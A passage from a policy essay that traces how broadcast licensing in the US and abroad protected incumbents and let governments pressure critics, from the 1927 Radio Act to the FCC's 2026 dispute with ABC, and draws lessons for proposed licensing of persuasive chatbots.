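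Hazlett concludes, partly from the timing of events, that lawmakers knowingly rejected property rights in radio frequencies, which Coase had supposed they overlooked. Until the summer of 1926, the Department of Commerce enforced a rule that whoever used a frequency first could keep it, and hundreds of stations started under that rule. The chaos on the airwaves lasted only from 9 July 1926, when Hoover stopped enforcing the rule, to 23 February 1927, when the Radio Act became law, according to passages from Hazlett's book in Overcoming Bias' *Hazlett's Political Spectrum*. About 200 stations began broadcasting in those seven months. In November, an Illinois court began to restore order without Congress by protecting the frequency of the *Chicago Tribune*'s station WGN against a newcomer, much as it would have protected property. Congress responded the next month by making stations sign away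 any claim to own their frequencies.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that station owners supplied the "public interest" wording of the Act. The owners also opposed opening more frequencies to broadcasting, and the Federal Radio Commission refused to do so. Of the more than 700 stations on the air in early 1927, fewer than 600 remained by 1934. Stations run by colleges, churches and unions suffered most, because the commission preferred stations with general programmes to what it called "propaganda stations". It explained in 1929 that there was "not room in the broadcast band for every school of thought", though its own refusal to widen the band had contributed to the shortage.

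In 1934 Congress re-enacted the 1927 law in whole. Hazlett (2014) treats this as a test of the competing explanations, since lawmakers who had made an honest mistake would have had seven years to notice it. Commercial broadcasters also lobbied against a proposal to reserve a quarter of broadcasting capacity for non-profit stations, and the Senate voted it down.

But lawmakers who sincerely wanted public control of radio would also be expected to favour re-enactment, and some said at the time that they wanted such control. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas warned in 1926 that American thought and politics would be largely "at the mercy of those who operate these stations". His fear of private power over opinion is close to the case for licensing chatbots today. And if station owners had written the law alone, they would presumably have kept the ownership of their frequencies that Congress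 made them give up. The 1927 Act was probably a bargain in which owners accepted a revocable licence in return for fewer competitors. Even so, the result was poor for the variety of opinion on air, because a remedy for concentrated power over radio left fewer people with that power.

### The television plan of 1952

The FCC stopped licensing new television stations in 1948 to work out how to avoid interference. When it resumed in 1952, 108 stations were on the air, all in the VHF band, which had only 12 channels. The FCC's new plan spread those channels thinly so that as many towns as possible could have a station, and put most of the additional stations on 70 new channels in the UHF band. UHF signals did not carry as far, and most television sets could not receive them. Congress did not require manufacturers to make new sets that received UHF until the 1960s, and by then many UHF stations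 had gone out of business.

Most cities therefore had at most three commercial stations that everyone could watch, so the country could support three national networks. DuMont, the fourth network, had proposed a plan that would have given most big cities at least four VHF channels. DuMont closed within four years of the FCC's decision, and no lasting fourth network appeared until Fox in 1986. In the 1970s ABC, CBS and NBC together still had about 90% of the evening audience, so most Americans got their national television news from one of three newsrooms in New York.

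The plan had a respectable public purpose, since a town with its own station could see its own news and candidates. The FCC also reserved 242 channels for educational stations, which later became the basis of public television. Under the three-part test, the damage to competition is clear but the evidence of intent is thin. The established stations benefited, but DuMont, also an established firm, lost. In this case, a well-meant engineering decision protected some incumbents from competition for thirty years.

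### Cable television

The evidence of capture is much stronger for cable. Cable companies began by serving towns with poor reception, and could soon offer viewers stations from distant cities. Broadcasters complained that this would ruin local stations. In 1966 the FCC barred cable systems in the 100 largest markets from importing distant stations unless they could show at a hearing that this would serve the public interest. The rule stopped cable from growing in most big cities for years. The FCC relaxed the rule in 1972, but limited the films and sports that cable channels could sell to subscribers, to keep them from outbidding free television.

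The public-interest argument was that cable would draw away paying viewers and leave poor and rural households with worse free programmes. A federal appeals court found almost nothing to support this when it struck down the limits on films and sports in *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977). The judges were also disturbed by private meetings in the months before the FCC adopted the rules. Broadcasters had met commissioners and staff some 18 times, cable companies nine times, and groups representing viewers not at all. In 1979 the FCC concluded from its own economic inquiry that imported stations did little harm to local ones, and it dropped the restriction on them the following year.

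C-SPAN, which televises Congress, started in 1979, and CNN in 1980. Both depended on satellites, so the FCC's rules were not the only thing that had held such channels back. But for more than a decade the FCC had protected existing stations' audiences from competition by cable, which gave viewers more sources of news, and its own study undermined its reason for doing so. Reason (2024), a libertarian magazine, makes similar complaints about FM radio and mobile phones, which the FCC took decades to make room for.

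### The expectation of renewal

Until 1996 a newcomer could challenge a station when its licence expired by promising better service. This was supposed to keep established stations under pressure, but they nearly always won. In 1969 the FCC alarmed the industry by giving the Boston channel of WHDH, which belonged to a newspaper company, to a group of local investors. Broadcasters lobbied Congress for protection, and within a year the FCC announced that it would no longer compare a station with its challengers if the station had given "substantial" service. An appeals court rejected that policy in 1971, but the FCC kept favouring existing stations case by case, and by 1982 the same court had accepted the practice. Congress abolished the comparisons in 1996.

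The court's reasons in 1982 were sensible. A challenger's promises may come to nothing, and an owner who could lose everything every three years would hardly invest in a newsroom. Both reasons apply to chatbot companies, which spend billions before they earn anything back. But renewal can't discipline a company that knows the regulator has nobody else to give the licence to. A chatbot licence would be an even weaker check than a broadcasting one, because refusing to renew it would free no channel for a better applicant, so the agency would have one more reason to renew.

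### Capture in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* about what capture of American AI policy would look like and how companies might bring it about. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information. The experts worried mainly about companies securing weak rules, no rules, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others, and less about licences that shut out competitors.

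Interviews with 17 people show what informed observers believe, but cannot establish that any company caused any policy. The finding still weakens the case for citing capture only as an argument against regulation, because a company can also capture the policy process to prevent a rule it fears. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, though Altman's support for licensing in 2023 is an exception. It expects as much pressure from the professions and businesses that AI threatens, including media companies. Newspapers and broadcasters compete with chatbots for news audiences, so they would have a commercial reason to ask for a strict persuasion licence.

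The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest early case against licensing models in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that the cost of building a capable model falls so quickly that a government would soon have to watch a vast number of developers, and that people with bad intentions would ignore the law. In their view, licensing would also concentrate the lawful market in a few companies, which would then decide what counts as acceptable speech. If thousands of products depended on the same model, a single flaw would affect all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred defences where AI output is put to use, such as social media platforms that detect coordinated propaganda.

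Training the most advanced models has become more expensive since then, which makes those few developers easier to monitor than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. But a model doesn't need to be the most advanced to persuade people. The small version of Llama matched GPT-4o at persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about enforcement therefore applies better to a persuasion licence than to one aimed at the most dangerous models.

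### The dispute between Amodei and Sacks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for the laboratories that build the most capable models. It would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside the companies, and would slow the use of each new model to build the next. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the proposal "regulatory capture". Sacks argued that big laboratories with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but the many companies that make small custom models cannot.

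Sacks objects partly to where the threshold is set. The proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of the figure he associates with the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as writing in October that some ideas in an earlier draft "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". A higher threshold would meet much of his objection, though VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download.

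Anthropic wrote that October draft and circulated it in Congress, and it drew the opposite accusation. It let the government block a model only by convincing a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of a catastrophe, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and it did not list persuasion among those risks. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft read as if the company's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws. Amodei's November essay says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. An established firm that wanted only to secure its position would probably not volunteer either of those concessions.

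Nobody has proved capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Sacks showed who might gain from the proposal, but not that it departs from the public interest, and Hashim's complaint does not show that either. Congress has also not passed the proposal. Both complaints are still good reasons to examine the details closely, since Anthropic would benefit from a law that its smaller competitors could not afford to comply with, and also from one that hardly restrained it.

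### What a persuasion licence would add

A licence based on persuasion would have unusually high fixed costs, because the best tests require human participants. At $4 a participant, the 588,000-person trial worked out earlier would cost about $2.4 million. That is about two cents per user for a company with 100 million users, but $47 per user for one with 50,000, which would have to pay again whenever it changed the model.

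Established companies would also have a large say in the tests, because they have written many of the existing ones and hold the data. They would have a financial interest in which test is chosen. Given Claude Fable 5.1's results, Anthropic would benefit from a licensing test that measured only manipulation, while a company whose model showed the reverse pattern would prefer a test of rational persuasion. Each could defend its preference truthfully with published research. A government body could design the tests instead. Britain's AI Security Institute led the large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so the state is capable of the work.

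The effect on open-weight models would depend on who needs the licence. If the developer needed one before release, the agency could rarely grant it, because it could not stop users from retraining the model or recall the copies if the developer broke a condition. In practice this would ban open-weight models, and companies that sell access to closed models would gain most. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that free models limit what those companies can charge even when few customers switch. In October 2026, for example, Meta gave away a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two desktop computers.

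A ban on open-weight models would also remove one solution to the problem that licensing is supposed to solve. Someone who thinks the popular chatbots lean to the left or the right can now build another from an open-weight model, without asking a large company or raising billions of dollars. The churches, colleges and unions that lost their radio stations to licensing after 1927 had once had the same kind of alternative. Propagandists would lose much less from a ban, because they could keep the copies they already have or download others from abroad.

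If the licence instead applied to operators of chatbots with large audiences, developers could release their models freely, and small services could use them without permission. This would not stop a campaign of fake accounts, but neither would a ban that the campaign ignored. It would protect established firms far less, and a licensing law meant to widen debate would have to take this form.

### Remedies and how they have worked

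The best evidence on independent evaluators comes from India. Factories in Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

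Anthropic's October draft resembled the old system in Gujarat in that it let laboratories pay their evaluators. The payment could not depend on the result, but evaluators needed no licence. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The Gujarat results suggest he is right, and that the remedy is to have someone other than the company choose the evaluator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with only about five leading laboratories, the government could also assess them itself, perhaps faster and more independently.

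Fees could pay for either arrangement, and a fee in proportion to revenue would spare small companies most of the cost of human trials. Drug companies have funded much of the FDA's work through fees since 1992, with a waiver for a small company's first application. The money came with deadlines for decisions, and reviews got faster. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed the analysis. A persuasion agency funded by fees would face the same pressure to decide quickly from companies that want to launch on time.

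Sunset dates, on which a law expires unless the legislature renews it, have rarely ended licensing. Many American states adopted them for licensed occupations in the 1970s, but Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States*, found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. As Stigler's theory predicts, licence holders defend licensing, and hardly anyone argues against them.

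Exempting small firms is the most direct way to deal with fixed costs, but incumbents may fight the exemption. In 2000 the FCC created a class of tiny FM stations for churches, schools and community groups, with a range of a few miles. The commercial broadcasters and National Public Radio told Congress that these stations would cause interference, and within the year Congress passed a law that ruled out most of them in the cities. In 2003 an engineering study that Congress had ordered found that the interference would be negligible, but Congress did not lift the restriction until the end of 2010. Legislators could avoid that delay by writing the exemption into a chatbot law from the start, with a user threshold high enough that a new company could grow for years before it needed a licence.

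## How American governments have used broadcast licences against critics

An agency that can protect established firms from competitors can also protect politicians from critics. American law forbids the FCC to censor programmes, and the agency has refused very few renewals. But administrations of both parties have influenced what stations broadcast by using the stations' fear of losing their licences.

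### Robert Shuler's station

Robert Shuler, a Methodist preacher in Los Angeles, used his church's radio station, KGEF, to accuse the city's officials of corruption. He attacked judges, the police and the local bar association, as well as Catholics and Jews. Some of his accusations were sound. He campaigned against the district attorney, Asa Keyes, whom a jury convicted in 1929 of taking bribes. Other broadcasts came close to blackmail. He once announced that he would reveal damaging information about an unnamed man unless the man gave $100, and several people sent money.

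Shuler's opponents challenged the renewal of his broadcast licence, and a Los Angeles citizen asked the Federal Radio Commission to refuse it. The official who heard the evidence recommended renewal, but the commissioners overruled him in November 1931. They gave Shuler's talks as a reason, calling them "sensational rather than instructive".

A federal appeals court upheld the commission's refusal to renew the licence of Shuler's station in *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Commission* (1932). Judge Duncan Groner wrote that radio would become a "scourge" if licence holders could use it to "inspire political distrust and civic discord" and answer only to people who sued them for slander. He saw no prior restraint, since Shuler could still attack officials anywhere but on the air. A year earlier, in *Near v. Minnesota*, the Supreme Court had protected a newspaper that made similar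 charges against officials in Minneapolis. Three weeks before Groner's ruling, about a quarter of California's voters had voted for Shuler, the Prohibition Party's candidate for the US Senate.

### Fairness complaints under Kennedy and Johnson

By the early 1960s, hundreds of small stations were selling airtime to conservative preachers, and Carl McIntire's programme alone ran on more than 400 of them. In December 1961 the union leaders Walter and Victor Reuther sent Attorney General Robert Kennedy a memo on how to weaken the far right. Among other measures, they suggested that the FCC encourage stations to give the other side free airtime.

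The fairness doctrine, which required stations to air contrasting views, made this possible. In 1963 the FCC ruled that a station had to air the opposing view for free if nobody would pay for the time. A small station that sold McIntire half an hour might owe his opponents a free half-hour, which it could avoid by dropping him.

Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, described the resulting campaign in his 1976 book *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment*. In 1963 a citizens' committee with links to the White House demanded free time to answer attacks on the nuclear test ban treaty. The Democratic National Committee used the same method in the 1964 election, when Lyndon Johnson was president. It sent 1,035 letters to stations and received 1,678 hours of free airtime. Bill Ruder, an organiser and former assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, told Friendly that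 the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue.

*Red Lion* grew out of this campaign. The Democratic National Committee had arranged to buy 50,000 copies of Fred Cook's book on Goldwater, and the man in charge of its complaints helped Cook demand a chance to reply. Justice White's opinion mentions none of this and dismisses the danger of self-censorship as speculative.

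The historian Paul Matzko, in *The Radio Right* (2020), blames the campaign for much of the later decline of McIntire's network. The campaign's effect is hard to measure because a station could drop a programme for many reasons. Anyone could file a fairness complaint, and a station that aired a reply gave its listeners the second view the rule was meant to provide. But the organisers wanted stations to drop the programmes altogether, and when one did, McIntire had no FCC ruling to appeal against. He later lost the licence for the religious station in Media, Pennsylvania, but local churches and civil rights groups led that challenge, and the FCC decided it under Richard Nixon.

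### Nixon and the *Washington Post*

The Nixon White House wanted friendlier news from the television networks. Networks need no licences, but the stations they own do, as do most of their other outlets. In September 1970 Charles Colson, an aide to Nixon, met the heads of the three networks and reported that they were "terribly nervous over the uncertain state of the law". In a December 1972 speech, Clay Whitehead, who ran the White House's telecommunications office, proposed longer licence terms for stations and warned that managers who failed to correct bias in network news would be held accountable when their stations' licences came up for renewal.

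The *Washington Post* was more exposed to licensing pressure than most newspapers because its parent company owned television stations in Jacksonville and Miami. On 15 September 1972, while the paper was investigating the Watergate burglary, Nixon told two aides that the *Post* would have "damnable, damnable problems". He mentioned that it owned a television station and would have to get the licence renewed. A White House tape recorded the conversation.

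Within four months, groups of local businessmen had applied to take over both licences, as the law then allowed at renewal. One of the challengers in Jacksonville had been finance chairman of Nixon's campaign in Florida. Katharine Graham, the *Post*'s publisher, wrote in her memoir that nobody challenged any other television station in the state that year. The company spent more than $1 million on lawyers. Its share price fell from $38 to $28 in the first two weeks and later to about $17. The whole stock market fell steeply in 1973 and 1974, so the challenges explain only part of the later drop.

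The challenges collapsed after Nixon resigned, and the *Post* kept both stations. Nobody has proved that the White House organised the applications, though the tape shows that Nixon expected the renewals to hurt the paper. The *Post* kept reporting on Watergate throughout. It could afford the lawyers, and the newspaper itself needed no licence.

### Kimmel and *The View*

Disney owns ABC and eight local ABC stations, which hold broadcast licences. In September 2024, after ABC's moderators fact-checked Donald Trump in a debate with Kamala Harris, he said the FCC should take away the network's licence. A conservative group then complained to the FCC about ABC's Philadelphia station. FCC staff dismissed the complaint four days before Trump took office. Two days after the inauguration, his new FCC chairman, Brendan Carr, revived it, along with complaints against CBS and NBC stations.

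In September 2025 ABC's late-night host Jimmy Kimmel made remarks about the murder of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), said on a podcast, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," adding that companies could act on Kimmel or there would be more work for the FCC. Nexstar and Sinclair, which own many ABC affiliates, announced that they would stop showing the programme, and ABC suspended it the same day. Nexstar was seeking the FCC's approval for a merger. Disney, which owns ABC, said it suspended the programme because some of the remarks were "ill-timed and thus insensitive". Kimmel returned within a week.

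In January 2026 the FCC published a notice warning television talk shows not to assume that they qualified for the equal-time rule's exemption for news interviews. According to ABC's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), Carr did not see the same need for action on talk radio, which favours conservative voices, although the rule applies equally there. On 11 February the FCC began an inquiry into *The View*, a daytime talk show, over its interview with James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. The agency had ruled in 2002 that the programme was exempt, but in March it ordered ABC to request a new ruling and gave the network less than 24 hours to confirm that it would.

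### The order of 28 April 2026

On 23 April 2026, Kimmel made a joke about the president and the first lady. Four days later, Trump called for ABC to fire him. The next day, the FCC ordered all eight ABC stations to apply for renewal within 30 days, although their licences were due to expire between 2028 and 2031. The FCC refused ABC's request for 60 more days. The day before the ABC order, it had sent a similar order to a small company called Bridge News, but until then it had not called in any licence early for more than 50 years.

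ABC's stations applied under protest on 28 May, the same day the FCC published its notice reminding all broadcasters of their public-interest obligations. The FCC later cited the notice as evidence that it was treating broadcasters alike. The notice also gave ABC a list of the subjects on which the agency could question its stations.

Six groups or individuals asked the FCC not to renew the stations' licences. More than 150,000 people sent short comments, most of them supporting the stations, which had run commercials urging viewers to write in. On 16 July Trump gave a prime-time address that ABC streamed online but did not broadcast. During the speech he said the networks that had declined to carry it should lose their licences. Within a week, Carr said the FCC would consider ABC's decision in the renewal review.

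### The FCC's defence

ABC and Disney sued on 18 August. In its brief of 3 September, the FCC (2026) said the order came from an investigation of discrimination at Disney and had nothing to do with Kimmel. Carr had told Disney about the investigation in March 2025, citing allegations in public reports and whistleblowers' documents that ABC set racial quotas for writers, directors and crew, used race-based hiring databases, and restricted some fellowships to certain groups. Executives' bonuses may also have depended on diversity targets. The FCC has good authority for examining such claims, because a federal appeals court held in 1988 that renewing a licence is not in the public interest if its holder has intentionally discriminated in employment.

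FCC staff sent Disney a first set of questions in June 2025 and a second in February 2026, and extended the deadlines for both. They found Disney's answers of 21 April 2026 seriously deficient. The FCC wanted to see company-wide policies that affected the stations, but Disney had "unilaterally limited" what it supplied. A rule whose present wording dates from 1979 lets the FCC demand an early renewal application if it considers one "essential to the proper conduct" of an investigation. The FCC ordered Disney to file early a week after receiving its answers. It argued that a renewal proceeding would help because it invites evidence from the public and can lead to a hearing, where the agency has wider access to information. Two of the petitions against ABC did discuss discrimination.

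The FCC also argued that the stations had lost nothing, because their licences would stay in force during the proceeding and any court appeal. It said that, in return for free frequencies, broadcasters had to answer questions about whether they served the public interest. Carr had raised the wider use of early reviews in March, before Kimmel's joke. He had also said that the FCC "should not operate as a speech police", and he maintained that he had not made up his mind about ABC.

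The FCC doubted that it could intimidate a company with annual revenue of $94 billion into silence. It argued that ABC did not seem afraid, since Kimmel and *The View* were still on the air and the network had declined to broadcast the president's speech. Finally, the government argued that Congress had given the appeals courts jurisdiction over challenges to FCC decisions, so ABC should wait for a decision and then appeal.

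### ABC's case

ABC replied that Disney had cooperated with the discrimination inquiry, answering more than 600 requests and handing over some 12,900 pages. The FCC's order also extended the review beyond hiring to whether ABC was meeting its public-interest obligations "more broadly". Carr's promise to consider the July speech confirmed that this included programming decisions unrelated to whether Disney discriminates against job applicants.

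The stations could not win an early renewal even with a perfect record, because the Communications Act forbids the FCC to renew a broadcast licence more than 30 days before it expires. The ABC station whose licence expires first had to wait until 2028. Until then, the agency could only rule against the stations or leave them waiting.

ABC also gave evidence that the pressure had changed its programmes. No political candidate had appeared on *The View* since the inquiry into the Talarico interview began. The programme had passed over several candidates and left out video clips it would otherwise have shown. Its producers used to choose guests by news value, audience interest and scheduling, but now also had to consider whether the FCC might cite an invitation as a reason to refuse renewal. The FCC answered that ABC had admitted its standards of newsworthiness were unchanged, and that an injunction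 against the renewal review would not end the separate inquiry into *The View*. The second point is fair, but in making the first the FCC overlooked the risk to renewal that producers now had to weigh.

The FCC's best argument is that its investigation began six months before Carr first commented on Kimmel. Kimmel therefore probably did not cause the investigation, but the lawsuit was about the later decision to put the licences at risk. Trump had also been demanding ABC's licence since 2024, before Carr opened any inquiry into hiring. FCC staff set out their complaints about Disney's answers in an eleven-page document, but they sent it to Disney's lawyers on 15 May, 17 days after the order.

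The FCC could have pursued the hiring question without involving the licences. *TF Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026), a filing from the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, urged the agency to bring an ordinary enforcement action if it had evidence that ABC had broken the employment rule. If the agency wanted to define the public interest more broadly, it could propose specific rules that broadcasters could challenge in court.

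### The injunction

Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington, a Biden appointee, denied ABC an urgent hearing on 20 August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Biden Judge Hands Round 1 to FCC Chairman Brendan Carr*. When she heard arguments in the autumn, ABC's lawyer compared waiting for the FCC's decision to sitting with one's "head on a guillotine", according to CBS News' *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*.

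On 25 November AliKhan granted a preliminary injunction that stopped the early renewal proceedings, and she rejected the FCC's request to dismiss the lawsuit. "This is not a close case," she wrote. She found it "no coincidence" that the review began the day after Trump's attack on Kimmel, and concluded that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders" (Commander, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*, 2026). In response to the argument that Disney was too big to frighten, she wrote that the proceedings alone were enough to "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness" because the stations could lose their licences, an "existential" penalty (Inquisitr, *Judge Loren AliKhan bars FCC from early review of ABC licenses*, 2026).

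AliKhan refused ABC's further request to bar the FCC from "any actions, formal or informal" that would coerce or threaten the network over its editorial choices. Associated Press' *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (2026) reported that she refused because ABC had not specified what those threats might be, apart from the early renewals. The inquiries into Disney's hiring and *The View* could continue, since ABC had not asked her to stop them. The chairman remained free to criticise ABC's programmes in public.

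The injunction lasts only while the case continues, and AliKhan has so far found only that ABC is likely to win. An FCC spokesperson called the decision "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law". Carr said the agency would appeal (Butts, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*, 30 November 2026).

### Why the threat is usually enough

Neither the *Post* nor ABC lost a licence, but both had to pay to defend one, and ABC changed its programmes. A station cannot tell in advance what the "public interest" forbids, so it has to guess which broadcasts an official might hold against it. In 1970 the networks were nervous about "the uncertain state of the law", which made it easier for Colson to press them.

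The value of a licence makes even a tiny risk expensive. Suppose a station is worth $400 million, and an interview with a controversial candidate would earn it $20,000 more in advertising than a cookery item. If the interview adds one chance in 10,000 that the station will lose its licence, the expected loss is:

$400,000,000 × 0.0001 = $40,000

Even before counting lawyers' fees, the station is better off broadcasting the cookery item, although it would almost certainly have kept its licence if it had aired the interview. A government can therefore influence many broadcasts while revoking hardly any licences, as long as owners believe it might revoke theirs.

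An official can prolong the pressure by not deciding. The complaint about the 2024 debate was still open in August 2026, almost 19 months after Carr revived it. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, had told Disney to expect no end in sight because "the process is the punishment". A court can review a licence refusal, but a station that gives in to the pressure has no refusal to appeal. ABC's memorandum cites the California radio station KCBS, which demoted a popular anchor and cut back its political programmes after the FCC opened an investigation into its reporting on immigration agents.

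AliKhan's ruling is good evidence that the courts can stop this kind of pressure. Other judges in Washington had recently blocked similar investigations by the Federal Trade Commission. After the ruling, Gomez called the FCC "a paper tiger whose threats crumble" when a broadcaster fights back. A broadcaster under the same pressure can now cite ABC's victory, which should make the next threat less frightening, at least to an owner who can afford to sue.

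ABC sued 112 days after the order, and the court took another 99 days to grant an injunction. That is quick for a lawsuit, but the injunction still came 211 days after the order and 22 days after the midterm elections. By then, the candidates whom *The View* had passed over had lost the publicity, and viewers had voted without hearing them on the show.

ABC also had unusually public evidence of motive. Trump and Carr made their statements on social media, on podcasts and at press conferences, so the judge could compare the dates of those statements with the date of the order. By contrast, the public learned about Nixon's threat to the *Post* only in 1974, and Friendly published Ruder's admission about a decade after the fairness campaign. ABC would have had a much harder case if the chairman had said nothing about Kimmel and had called in the licences six weeks after the joke, citing the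 hiring inquiry.

A chatbot licence would give officials the same kind of leverage, and the public would be less likely to notice its use. Millions of viewers knew at once that Kimmel was off the air, but if a chatbot company retrained its model to criticise the president a little less harshly, each user would see only a plausible answer. The company would also have more to lose from a single licensing decision. ABC could lose its eight stations and still reach most of the country through affiliates that other companies own, whereas a national chatbot licence would cover the whole service.

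Limiting the licence to politically neutral conditions would offer only limited protection. The dispute over ABC's licences formally concerned hiring records, not programmes. If a chatbot company had to disclose how it trains its models, an official who objected to what the chatbot said could make the same accusation, that the company had given the regulator incomplete answers. Lawmakers could try to prevent this with long fixed terms, a presumption of renewal and a ban on censorship. ABC's stations already had all three, but the early-renewal rule let the FCC reopen their licences years ahead of schedule. A chatbot law would need to prohibit early reopening and require the agency to use fines for ordinary breaches before it could put the licence at risk.

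## Licensing and independent regulators in other countries

ABC's stations stayed on the air while a judge considered their case. RCTV in Venezuela, ABS-CBN in the Philippines and Klubrádió in Hungary, all critical of their governments, lost their frequencies and had to contest the decisions afterwards. Germany and Britain have tried to prevent such cases by keeping ministers out of licensing decisions.

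### RCTV in Venezuela

Radio Caracas Televisión (RCTV), Venezuela's oldest channel, had 28% of the audience in 2006 by its lawyers' figures, just ahead of its rival Venevisión. The government accused it of backing the brief 2002 coup against President Hugo Chávez. In December 2006, an interviewer asked Chávez whether a channel's owners had the right to declare themselves enemies of the government. He replied that in that case the government had the right to decide whether to grant them a concession (a broadcasting licence). On 28 December he told the armed forces that RCTV would not get a new concession.

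Three months later, the telecommunications minister, who also headed the regulator, issued the formal decision. The president appointed the regulator's four other directors and could remove them. The minister said that the 20-year concession had simply run out and that the state needed the frequency for a public channel, which would open the airwaves to more voices. Two days before RCTV closed in May 2007, Venezuela's Supreme Court gave the new channel temporary use of RCTV's transmitters.

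In *Case of Granier et al. (Radio Caracas Televisión) v. Venezuela* (2015), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled by six votes to one that Venezuela had violated freedom of expression. The judges accepted that RCTV had no right to automatic renewal and that a wider range of voices was a legitimate aim. But only one of the official statements in evidence mentioned that aim, while most of the others attacked the channel's politics or conduct. The court concluded that the government had cited the aim to make its decision not to renew look lawful. The court also rejected the coup as a justification, because nobody had shown that the state ever penalised RCTV for its part in it. Venevisión, whose concession expired on the same day, had softened its coverage and stayed on the air.

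After RCTV lost its concession, it could reach only viewers with cable or satellite, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Regional court orders Venezuela to reinstate RCTV on the air* (2015). Its appeal in the Venezuelan courts had been stuck at the evidence stage since June 2008. The Inter-American Court ordered Venezuela to restore the concession, but Venezuela's Supreme Court declared the judgment unenforceable within days of its announcement. In November 2026, the government and opposition negotiators agreed to regularise the concessions of seven outlets. Garrido (2026) reports in *Mesa de diálogo regulariza las concesiones de siete medios* that the agreement has no deadlines or criteria and leaves out hundreds of closed stations.

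### ABS-CBN in the Philippines

A Philippine broadcaster needs a franchise from Congress, which can last 25 years. President Rodrigo Duterte had long threatened to block a new one for ABS-CBN, one of the country's largest networks, complaining among other things that the network had failed to run campaign advertisements he had paid for. Congress let the old franchise expire on 4 May 2020, and the next day the telecommunications commission ordered the network off the air. On 10 July, after 12 hearings, a House committee voted 70 to 11 against a new franchise (SunStar, 2020).

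The committee's working group gave many reasons, including a former chairman's dual citizenship, securities that allegedly favoured foreigners, tax avoidance, poor labour practices, inappropriate programmes and "meddling in politics" (Reportr, 2020). Tax officials had already testified that the network was up to date with its taxes. *Did Duterte target ABS-CBN news network?* (Santos, 2020) reports that the government denied Duterte's criticism had anything to do with the vote. His threats make that hard to believe, but a court would have had to examine the motives of 70 legislators, each of whom could cite a different reason.

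ABS-CBN moved its programmes to cable and the internet, and in October 2020 it began buying time on another company's channel. People in remote areas who relied on its free signal lost more than viewers in Manila did. In August 2020 the Philippine Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the shutdown because the House vote had made it moot. No regional human rights court covers Southeast Asia, so ABS-CBN could not get a ruling like RCTV's. A Social Weather Stations poll found that 75% of Filipino adults wanted Congress to renew the franchise, but the pollster published it the day after the vote, as Tordesillas (2020) complains in *House panel's votes on ABS-CBN do not reflect people's sentiments*.

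### Klubrádió in Hungary

Klubrádió, a Budapest station critical of Viktor Orbán's government, had a seven-year contract for its frequency, which the Media Council could extend by five years. The council refused because the station had twice broken a rule requiring monthly reports on its broadcasting quotas. Klubrádió had paid fines for these lapses, but Hungarian law ruled out renewal after any repeated breach, however small.

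Parliament elected the council's members for nine years by a two-thirds majority. Such a rule normally forces parties to agree on candidates, but Orbán's party alone held two-thirds of the seats. Courthouse News reported that critics said the council was full of Orbán loyalists. A Budapest court upheld the refusal on 9 February 2021, and five days later the station went off the air and continued online. By then it had bid for its old frequency in a new tender. The council rejected the bid in March because of errors in the programme schedule and the station's negative net worth, although the published conditions had not mentioned net worth.

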